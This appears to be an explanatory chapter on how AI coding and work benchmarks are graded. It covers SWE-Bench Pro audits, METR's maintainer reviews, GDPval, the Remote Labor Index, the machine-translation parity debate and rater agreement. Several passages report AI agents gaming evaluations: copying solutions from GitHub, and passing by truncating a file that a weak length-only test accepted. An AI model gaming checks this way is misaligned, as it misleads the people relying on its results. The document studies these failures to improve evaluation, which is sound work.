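According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A score of 80.3 percent means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, and a system that solved all of those and no others would score 65.9 percent. At least 105 of the 587 passes would then have come from broken tasks.

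An agent can pass a broken task because the tests cover too little or because it guesses the name that a strict test requires. It may also remember the human solution from training or find it online. Dan and colleagues examined one frontier model's runs and found that it had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those 351 tasks.

The score means that the system solved between 70 and 100 percent of the sound tasks. If it passed all 249 broken tasks, it solved 338 of the 482 sound ones. If it passed only 105 broken tasks, it solved every sound one. A separate score on the sound tasks would give the exact figure. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that leaderboards should publish such a score, along with their audits and the hidden requirements in their tests.

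The increase in scores over time is more reliable than the scores themselves. Broken tasks can account for at most 34 of the 57 points gained, so at least 23 points came from sound tasks, though memory and copying may explain some of those. A gap of two or three points between leading models is weak evidence that one is better, because they may differ only in how many broken tasks they happened to pass.

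Dan and colleagues, whose team includes people from Scale AI, repaired the benchmark and released the result in October 2026. They changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66 percent. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30 percent, because 223 of the repairs only changed files used for grading, for example to stop a program from running thousands of irrelevant tests. In 141 tasks, or 19 percent, the tests required something the task did not state.

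Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 remaining tasks. It is newer than the models in the earlier results, so the repairs do not explain the whole rise, but they clearly mattered. One task required agents to list the applications on a Mac, keeping the names exactly as they found them. Agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample", and no agent had solved the task. Once the instruction mentioned removing the suffix, all five systems in the comparison solved it.

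### How much bad work passes

A score near 100 percent on repaired tasks may still be too high, because Dan and colleagues left the hidden tests almost unchanged. They discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests and added one check to another task. Other research suggests false passes are more widespread.

For SWE-bench Verified, the estimates vary with the method. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 7.8 percent of the changes counted as correct failed the developers' full set of tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added new tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing changes, or 20 percent. In one task, the original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 changes that could not handle any other kind passed.

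Adding tests can make grading too strict again. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected its new tests, found 53 tasks where they depended on the behaviour of the human solution, and revised or removed those tests before counting. Extra tests that a program derives from one human solution tend to reflect that solution's choices, much as Freitag and colleagues' second ordinary reference shared the patterns of the first.

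*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid fitting tests to one solution by writing them from the instruction. An agent reads a submission that passed, looks for a requirement it may violate, and writes a test for that requirement. The human solution has to pass the new test, which guards against wrong expectations. A second agent then compares the test with the instruction alone and rejects it if it demands more. On submissions written by GPT-5.6, this method overturned 7.6 percent of the passes on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2 percent on the original SWE-Bench Pro, lowering the Pro score from 51.4 to 36.4 percent.

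The figure for Pro is far above the 4 to 9 percent of tasks in which OpenAI's reviewers mainly saw low coverage. Part of the difference may come from the long lists of requirements in Pro, since an agent that violates any one of them can lose its pass. Tests written specially for a benchmark did no better. On DeepSWE, which has long tasks and hand-written tests, Yao and colleagues overturned 43.5 percent of the passes. One submission shortened a compressed file by cutting off its end, which made the file unreadable, but it passed the official test because the test compared only lengths. Language models made all the judgments about what the instructions required, so these percentages are less certain than the individual failures, which anyone can reproduce by running the tests.

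### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Code that does everything the issue asks may still be unusable as it stands, for example because it is hard to read or lacks documentation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with human review in two studies.

In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large repositories. The tasks had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the human-written tests 38 percent of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its changes and judged that none could be merged as is. Only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests, so the contrast between 38 percent and zero rests on very few cases. These four passing changes all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not work correctly.

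METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each change mergeable. For the four that passed, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task. Like post-editing, this measure gives partial credit, which a count of mergeable changes does not, though the estimates were rough and did not come from the original programmers.

In the second study (METR, 2026), four active maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. The changes covered 95 tasks from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a change came from a person or a model. They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 percent.

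METR divided each model's merge rate by that 68 percent baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge for 34 percent of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50 percent. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24 points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 35 points before the adjustment. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even allowing for their strictness with human work. Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the issue or broke other code, while others were just badly written.

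METR warns against reading this as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and revise their work. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the study covered only three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. METR found some evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but this result depended on which models METR included.

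Later benchmarks with newer models show a similar gap, though unlike in METR's study, maintainers don't read each change. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* first tests whether a change works and then applies automated checks of its quality, including a rubric and a comparison with an expert's solution. The results below come from the lower part of the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page.

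| Model | Passes the tests | Passes the tests and the quality checks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 35.8% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5% | 2.1% |

Between half and four-fifths of the changes that worked failed on quality. GPT-5.4 passes the tests more often than GLM-5.2 but ranks below it when quality is also graded. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers write down in advance what they would require before merging a change, which took more than 40 hours per task. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 51.8 percent on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. Both benchmarks come from companies that sell AI products or services. The companies chose tasks that are hard for current models, so the low scores do not estimate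 how often everyday changes would be merged.

### Why METR found so few false fails

For its main result, METR assumed that a maintainer would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 tasks. Only one task (3.7 percent) had a change that the tests rejected but a maintainer would merge. OpenAI examined the same benchmark and found faults in 82 tasks, mostly tests that could reject working code.

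The two results measure different things. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a correct solution could fail the tests, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge a change that had failed them. A change might work, fail the tests because of a function's name, and still be too badly written to merge. Of the changes that passed, the maintainers rejected about a third of those written by humans and more than half of those written by AI, so they would have rejected many working changes in the failing group as well.

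OpenAI and METR also chose different cases. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, while some of METR's models dated from 2024 and early 2025. This matters because faulty tasks can account for a larger share of a stronger model's failures. A model that solves 81 percent of SWE-bench Verified fails about 95 tasks, so the 82 faulty ones could explain most of its failures. A model that solves 40 percent fails 300, and the same faults could explain at most 27 percent of them. OpenAI's published examples of unfair tests also come from pylint, SymPy and Django, none of which is among METR's three projects. The sample of 27 tasks is small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for one case in 27 extends from almost zero to about 19 percent.

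METR's figure is therefore good enough for METR's purpose, since correcting for so few false fails hardly changes the 24-point gap. But it does not show that the tests rarely reject working code. OpenAI's audits are a better guide to that for strong models, whose remaining failures are concentrated in faulty tasks.

### Final-state checks

Tasks involving spreadsheets, bookings or calendar entries have no tests from a merged code change, so benchmark builders often check the final state. These checks don't depend on the order of the agent's steps, but they are still unfair if the task allows several good end states and the check accepts only one.

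Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, found tests written for one solution in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs. One task is to schedule a meeting by email and calendar. An agent that succeeds by a slightly different path, or with a small difference in format, gets zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. Another task is to read emails, find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The check makes a single comparison with a reference file, so an agent that gets dozens of steps right still scores zero if it deviates once. A leading model scored zero on this task, while two weaker models got full marks.

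Final-state checks can also be too lenient. Shi and colleagues used coding models to write 603 checks for office tasks, and all 603 gave the reference full marks. The team then corrupted the most important number in the deliverables for 38 tasks, the kind of error that makes a document useless. None of the 38 graders failed the corrupted version, and 25 still gave it a perfect score. In the other 13, a check detected the wrong number but carried so little weight that the overall score fell by only 0.4 to 10.7 percent.

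The sales memo that reports 31 percent growth instead of 6 would easily pass such a grader. Shi and colleagues recommend failing the whole deliverable if a central fact is wrong, and testing every new check on deliberately damaged work before using it. Testing a check on the reference solution shows only whether it accepts one good solution.

### Writing tests that accept other solutions

The cleanest approach is to test only what a user of the software could observe. *ProgramBench* (2026) gives the agent a finished program without its source code and asks it to rebuild the program. The tests run commands and compare the results, so they cannot depend on the names of internal functions. The agent can run the original to find out what any command should do. But few tasks come with such a complete description of the right behaviour, and this approach cannot be used to grade written work such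 as a memo.

When a test needs a particular name or format, the instruction can state it. Dan and colleagues followed the rule that an instruction must mention any behaviour the tests check, but not how the human solution achieves it. They added a revised instruction to the benchmark only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human solution, wrote code from it that passed the tests. But long instructions leave the agent fewer decisions to make. Snorkel AI shows one task from the original SWE-Bench Pro whose instruction is 6,008 characters long and contains about 39 names from the code. An agent that follows it shows it can carry out a detailed plan, which is a different skill from making one.

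Another precaution is to try the tests on a different correct solution before any agent attempts the task. People who create FrontierCode tasks write a valid alternative to their own solution and loosen the grading if it fails. They also write a lazy or incorrect solution to check whether it passes. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies the same idea to existing tasks. Its AI auditors may call a test unfair only after writing an alternative fix and showing that it fails the test. A reviewer must still judge whether the alternative is a reasonable reading of the task, but can examine actual code when doing so.

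Tests can also adapt to each submission. FrontierCode uses a language model to adjust the tests, or the code around them, when a solution differs in function names or the wording of error messages. Snorkel AI has an agent write tests to fit each submission, following instructions from experts. This allows much shorter and more natural requests, because the agent being graded no longer has to guess the names the tests expect. But the grader has to decide which differences are superficial, and a model that adapts a test too loosely can pass a solution with a real fault.

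## Side-by-side comparison with a human's work

In a side-by-side comparison, a rater gets the request, the files that came with it and two unlabelled deliverables, one by a professional and one by an agent. The rater then picks the better deliverable or calls a tie.

Suppose the professional wrote the revenue memo and the agent wrote the volume memo. A sales manager might well prefer the agent's memo, even though its BLEU score would be close to zero. But the result still depends on how good the professional's memo is. If the professional had written the flawed memo, with its 31 percent growth, almost any honest memo would beat it.

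### Win rates and Elo ratings

The win rate is the share of comparisons the agent wins. Researchers often add ties to the wins, since a tie means the agent's work was as good as the professional's. A score of 50 percent then no longer means the agent and the professional are equally good. If they are equally good and raters call 20 percent of comparisons a tie, each side wins 40 percent, and the agent's wins plus ties come to 60 percent.

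Elo ratings, which come from chess, place many competitors on one scale using the results of contests between pairs. If A has the rating R_A and B has the rating R_B, A should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

of their contests. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time. Only the differences between ratings have a meaning. If the contests never include a human, the ratings show which models beat which others, but not whether any of them works as well as a professional.

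### GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and GDPval-AA

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote for a client. People with an average of 14 years in the occupation based the tasks on their own work and supplied a deliverable for each. An average of five reviewers then checked each task.

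OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and uses them for its expert comparisons. Each model attempts each task three times, and three raters from the occupation compare each attempt with the professional's deliverable. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison takes more than an hour on average, so grading one model takes about a year of full-time work for one person.

Blinding hides who made each deliverable so that raters' opinions of AI don't affect their choice. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content, and they acknowledge that raters may have recognised some models. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

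*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, including architectural plans, product animations, games and music. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the team the brief, the input files and the finished work. Raters see the freelancer's deliverable labelled as the reference, so the comparison is not blind. They decide whether the agent's version satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three raters vote, and the automation rate is the share of projects that the agent passes. The team first tried a rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

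GDPval-AA, run by the company Artificial Analysis, uses GDPval's public tasks but no human work or human raters. According to Brand and Burnham, Gemini 3 Pro judges the models' deliverables against one another, and these comparisons are converted into Elo ratings.

| Benchmark | Compared with | Who compares | Best result in the 2025 paper | Best result in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A professional's work, unlabelled | Experts from the occupation | 47.6% wins plus ties (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% wins plus ties (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
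| Remote Labor Index | A freelancer's work, labelled | Trained raters and subject experts | 2.5% accepted (Manus) | 4% accepted (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| GDPval-AA | Other models' work | A judge | – | Elo only: Claude Opus 4.6 well ahead of GPT-5.2 |

The February figures come from Brand and Burnham. Stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 have appeared since, so the current best scores are probably higher.

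GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 percent was 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties, so experts preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's. The ordinary GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had 50 percent wins and 21 percent ties. It trailed the Pro version by 10 points on wins but only 3 on wins plus ties, so readers need to know whether a leaderboard counts ties.

The gap between 74 and 4 percent comes mainly from the tasks. The projects in the Remote Labor Index take people about four times as long, and most require images, sound or 3D models, which AI systems handle less well than text. The agents also lacked standard programs such as Photoshop, and the first ones tested had at most an hour per project.

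A pass rate can hardly separate the models when almost every project fails. In the 2025 results, Manus completed about six projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro about two. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had raters judge which of two agents' deliverables was closer to an acceptable result. With the human rating fixed at 1,000, Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. The 98-point gap means that Manus should win about 64 percent of comparisons between the two.

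### Microsoft's claim of human parity

Translation researchers have already argued publicly about comparing machines with professionals. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated news as well as professional translators. Their intuitive definition was that a machine reaches human parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human's. To measure this, they defined parity statistically, as no significant difference between people's scores for the machine's translations of a test set and their scores for the human translations.

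Bilingual crowd workers (people hired online for small jobs) saw one sentence at a time and scored from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and a professional translation that the team ordered averaged 68.5. The test set's original human translation, which was known to contain errors, averaged 62.1. If the team had kept that version as its standard, the machine would have looked far better than a human.

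Hassan and colleagues ran the evaluation three times, repeated it on three other samples of sentences, and mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters. They also wrote that parity did not mean error-free translation, and that the result might not carry over to other languages or subjects.

### What changed the verdict

Two groups tested the same translations again that year: Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, and Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), members of both groups combined their results and added a second professional translation.

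The first four rows of the table give ratings that come from contests, as Elo ratings do. The last three rows give the percentage of comparisons in which professional translators found the human or the machine version more accurate. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Condition | Human | Machine | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are not translators | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |
| Raters are professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
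| Source first written in English | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Source first written in Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Single sentences | 41% | 50% | No |
| Whole articles | 52% | 37% | Yes |
| Whole articles, second human translation | 50% | 41% | No |

**Expertise.** Toral and colleagues compared how two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology judged translation quality. The translators saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations, and they agreed with each other more than the researchers did (a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13). Two translators are too few to represent the profession, and later evidence on this point is mixed.

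Evaluation moved from sentences to whole articles because a rater who sees only one sentence has little reason to object to a name that is inconsistent with the rest of the article. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep names consistent. In one article, it called the same app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

About half of the test sentences were originally English. The test's organisers had translated them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and this half of the test set had a less varied vocabulary. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed the scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers. Without this easier half, the human translation was significantly better, so the claim of parity did not hold for sentences first written in Chinese.

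Two professional translations of the same text can differ more than a human and a machine translation. For the second human translation, the agency had a native English speaker edit the text heavily, and the result read well but had lost content. One bilingual researcher, who did not know where each version came from, found missing content in 62 of 150 sentences, against 22 in the first human translation and 34 in the machine translation. The machine translation again matched the human one on accuracy, though raters still found the human text much more fluent. When translators compared the two human versions for accuracy across whole articles, they preferred the first in 64 percent of cases and the second in 27 percent.

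Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, examined three further claims from the 2019 WMT conference. For English to Russian, translators preferred the human version by 42 to 34 percent, which refuted the claim of parity. For English to German, WMT's raters had ranked the machine above the human, but Toral's translators showed no significant preference (37 percent for the human, 35 percent for the machine).

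For German to English, the result depended on which of two professional translations the machine translation was compared with. The two raters who were translators were almost evenly split between the machine translation and the weaker human one. Both preferred the better human translation to the machine's, one by 46 to 34 percent and the other by 57 to 35 percent. The one rater who was not a translator preferred the machine translation to both human ones.

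Toral asks whether a machine should have to match an average professional or the best one, as in chess, where Deep Blue played the world champion. He also asks whether a difference that only a translator notices should count, since most users of machine translation are not translators. Neither question has a general answer. A company that wants to replace an average contractor needs a different comparison from a hospital that cannot tolerate a single serious error.

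The systems have improved greatly since then. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) report that some researchers now claim "layman human parity" for widely used languages, and that leading systems score so close to the top of standard tests that the tests barely separate them. Yet the paper's collection of hard cases includes the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", for which Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose a Czech word for female nurses. Contributors deliberately looked for failures, so the collection does not show how common such errors are, but an average score over ordinary sentences can easily miss them.

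### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk noted in 2018 that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equality. Microsoft's definition requires only a lack of evidence for a difference, so a bad experiment can meet it by failing to detect a difference that exists.

Under Microsoft's definition, careless raters and small samples make a finding of parity more likely. Suppose careful raters would prefer the human's work in 70 percent of comparisons, but the actual raters get 30 percent of their choices wrong at random. They will then prefer the human's work in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, a standard significance test requires a split of at least 61 to 39. These raters would produce such a split in only about 3 of 10 experiments, and the other 7 would end in a finding of parity. Tripling the number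 of comparisons would raise the chance of detecting the difference to nearly 80 percent.

In each of Microsoft's three additional samples, the professional translation scored higher than the best system, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points out of 100. None of these differences was significant alone, so the researchers counted each sample as parity. Hassan and colleagues chose not to pool the samples because pooling could have distorted their adjustment for strict and lenient raters.

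To support a claim of equality, researchers can state beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the true difference is very probably smaller. If the acceptable range is 45 to 55 percent, this takes nearly 400 independent comparisons, even when the result is exactly 50-50. GDPval has 1,980 comparisons per model, but each task and its human deliverable appear in nine of them, so they carry less information than comparisons on 1,980 separate tasks would.

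Random errors by raters pull any result towards an even split. This probably affects GDPval's results, because its experts agree with each other only about 71 percent of the time. The errors would have made Claude Opus 4.1, which lost slightly more often than it won or tied, look better than it was, and they would make GPT-5.2 Pro's lead look smaller than it is.

### The same questions for agent benchmarks

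GDPval's raters have relevant expertise because they work in the occupation they are grading. Mazeika and colleagues instead told raters to think like a reasonable client, who may not notice that a floor plan would be hard to build. This may have made raters lenient, but it cannot have raised the scores much, because few deliverables passed and the team rechecked every one that did.

False fails are harder to rule out. Two members of the team re-examined agents' work on 50 randomly chosen projects and found none, so they conclude with 95 percent confidence that the false-fail rate is at most 5.8 percent. But the best score was only 2.5 percent. If 5.8 percent of the rejected deliverables had been good, the true score would have been about 8 percent, which is still low, but about three times the reported score.

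Raters in both benchmarks see whole deliverables, so they avoid the problem of isolated sentences. They can still miss faults that appear only when someone opens the input files. The flawed sales memo reads well, and a rater would find the error only by recalculating the growth figure from the sales data. GDPval's raters spent an average of 109 minutes on their first comparison for a task, while the professionals needed 404 minutes to do the work. In the Remote Labor Index, raters spent an average of 11.4 minutes, with a suggested limit of 20, and could stop at the first critical flaw.

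Eleven minutes is enough for a rater to reject a corrupted file, or an 8-second video when the client asked for 8 minutes, and many of the failures in 2025 were that obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expect comparisons to take longer, and raters to agree less, as agents improve. They suggest using more experienced raters and giving them more time.

GDPval's tasks are tidier than real work because the requests include the full context, which an employee often has to find out first. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham found that about 5 percent of the public tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

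If some of the human deliverables are poor, a model can win most of its comparisons even though it usually loses to sound professional work. Suppose a model wins 40 percent of its comparisons with sound work and all of its comparisons with poor work. If the professional's work is poor on 20 percent of the tasks, the model's win rate is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52 percent. The Remote Labor Index partly guards against this by also requiring that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. But its raters had to excuse minor flaws in the agent's work if the freelancer's work had similar ones.

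GDPval has no such second condition. Reviewers rated the quality of its public tasks 4.47 out of 5 on average, but that rating does not measure how the human deliverables would fare against other professionals' work. A direct test would be to have a second professional do some of the tasks and mix the results, unlabelled, with the agents'. If the second professional beat the first only 40 percent of the time, a model with the same win rate would appear to match a professional rather than fall short of one.

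Brand and Burnham are also concerned that little is known about how the benchmarks keep experts from judging by superficial features. In GDPval's 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for layout and formatting, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points when the team added instructions mostly about checking the appearance of its files. Before that, over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Clients do care about appearance, but such a gain does not show that the model's analysis improved.

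A win rate also counts all losses the same, whether the deliverable was usable but slightly less detailed than the professional's or could injure someone. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine deliverables by GPT-5 that had lost to the human's. The experts considered about 23 percent of them better than the human's work after all, and nearly half acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29 percent bad or worse, including some 3 percent that would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

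## How far human experts agree

When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losses in GDPval, they overturned almost a quarter of them. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had already merged. A verdict on open-ended work therefore depends partly on who gives it. Researchers measure how much by having two or more people grade the same work and comparing their grades.

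### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, can be high simply because one answer dominates. For example, if two sales managers each pass or fail 100 memos from a mixed batch and 100 from a batch in which nearly all the memos are good, they can agree more often on the second batch just because they both pass most of it.

| | Mixed batch | Mostly good batch |
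|---|---|---|
| Both managers pass the memo | 45 | 88 |
| Both fail it | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first manager passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second manager passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the mostly good batch, each manager passes 93 memos, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23.

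The low kappa points to a real weakness, because a failing grade from one manager is a poor guide to the other's decision. In the batch of mostly good memos, at least one manager failed 12, but both failed only 2. The low kappa does not prove that the managers were careless. They disagreed ten times in each batch, and a batch with hardly any bad memos gives them little chance to show they can recognise one, so readers need the counts as well as kappa.

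Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed disagreement) / (average disagreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data, whichever items they belong to. For numerical scores, the disagreement is usually the squared difference.

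Suppose one manager gives three memos 2, 5 and 8 points out of 10, and another gives them 4, 5 and 6. The squared differences are 4, 0 and 4, so their average, D_o, is 2.67. Across all pairs of the six scores, the average squared difference is 8. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2.67 / 8 = 0.67. The correlation between the managers' scores is 1, because both sets of scores rise in equal steps from the first memo to the third. Alpha is lower because it compares the scores themselves, and one manager spreads them more widely. Many researchers require an alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions, and the managers only just reach it.

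### From scores to marked errors

In WMT's first evaluation, in 2006, raters scored translations from 1 to 5 for fluency (how natural the text sounds) and adequacy (how much of the meaning it keeps). In the 2007 round, two raters gave the same fluency score 40 percent of the time and the same adequacy score 38 percent of the time, for kappas of 0.25 and 0.23. When raters ranked several translations of a sentence instead, they agreed on 58 percent of the pairs, for a kappa of 0.37. All three kappas were calculated as if a guessing rater would use every answer equally often. Real raters prefer some answers, so the usual correction for chance agreement would probably give lower values.

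Ranking was WMT's official method from 2008 to 2016, but Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) pointed out that raters did not agree particularly well even on which of two translations was better. Raters who saw the same pair twice often contradicted their earlier choice.

In 2017 WMT adopted direct assessment, in which a rater scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100, mainly for adequacy. Earlier experiments had suggested raters were more consistent on a continuous scale than on a five-point one. The organisers averaged the scores and could adjust them for strict and lenient raters. To save money, they relied on researchers and crowd workers rather than professional translators.

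Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) requires raters to justify their scores by marking each faulty stretch of text and giving it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into penalty points. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) assigns 5 points to a major error, 1 to a minor error, 0.1 to a minor punctuation error and 25 to a passage too garbled to analyse. Raters can also label a mark "neutral" to record a purely subjective opinion, which adds no points. Under MQM, the mistranslation "Sales fell by six percent", which earned a BLEU score of 0.78, would get 5 penalty points, and the good translation that earned 0.29 would get none.

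Error span annotation (ESA) is similar to MQM but cheaper. Raters mark errors and their severity but not their category, then give the whole translation a score from 0 to 100.

When raters mark errors in a text, their agreement needs a different measure. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) explains that Cohen's kappa requires a fixed list of items for both raters to grade, but a marked stretch of text can start and end anywhere. Researchers therefore often use F1, treating one rater's marks as correct.

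### What experts see that crowd workers miss

Freitag and colleagues re-graded ten translations of each text from WMT 2020. Three of the ten were by humans for English-German, and two for Chinese-English. Six professional translators per language pair marked errors with MQM while viewing the whole document, and each segment received three ratings. Separate groups of professionals and crowd workers scored the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

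The table shows where each group ranked the human translations and the machine translation that did best under MQM.

| Translation | Official WMT rank | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German, human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English-German, human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English-German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English-German, best machine | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
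| Chinese-English, human A | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese-English, human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese-English, best machine | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Professionals using either method ranked every human translation above every machine translation. In the official Chinese-English ranking, the only human translation came last of nine. The raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with a reference instead of the Chinese text. The official English-German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, so lack of expertise is a weaker explanation for that ranking.

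The clearest evidence about expertise comes from comparing the crowd workers with the professionals who used the same 0–6 scale and had the same context. The crowd workers gave only one rating per segment and the professionals gave three, but over about 2,000 Chinese-English segments, chance alone is unlikely to explain why the crowd workers ranked a human translation seventh.

The English-German paraphrase is the same kind of text as the paraphrased references that improved BLEU, but the official raters ranked it last of ten. Freitag and colleagues suggest that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. If so, the ranking reflects grader bias that hiring more raters of the same kind would not have corrected.

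Expertise mattered more than marking errors for ranking whole systems, since the professionals' simple scores ranked them in almost the same order as error marking did. But on single segments the two methods agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.5. The study assumes that MQM can serve as the standard for judging the other methods, but a separate group of translators reached a similar ranking without it.

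Even trained experts differed in strictness. Among the six Chinese-English raters, the strictest gave 26 percent more penalty points than average and the most lenient gave 29 percent fewer. These differences had little effect on the ranking because each rater graded all ten versions of a document. The team estimated that a reliable ranking would still need about 950 rated segments per system for English-German and 3,700 for Chinese-English.

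### People and language models marking the same errors

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), a study from Apple, compares people and models on both MQM and ESA. It uses existing WMT ratings and a new collection covering 70 language pairs. The models Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B marked the same texts as the people.

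The table gives the F1 between two people and the range of F1 for the four models compared with people. In the "any error" columns, two marks match if they overlap by at least one character. In the "minor error" columns, both annotators must also call the error minor.

| Texts and method | Any error: two people | Any error: model and person | Minor error: two people | Minor error: model and person |
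|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023, MQM | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| 70 language pairs, MQM | 0.36 | 0.23–0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15–0.19 |
| WMT 2025, ESA | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.16 |

Two people often mark different errors in the same translation, and they agree even less about minor errors. As translation systems improve, the best differ from the rest mainly in their minor errors, so ranking them depends mainly on the errors that raters mark least consistently.

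Krippendorff's alpha for the scores also stayed below the 0.667 threshold for nearly all language pairs, both between people and between models and people. Almaghout and colleagues note that this threshold may be unrealistic for such detailed work, and that nobody has established a better one.

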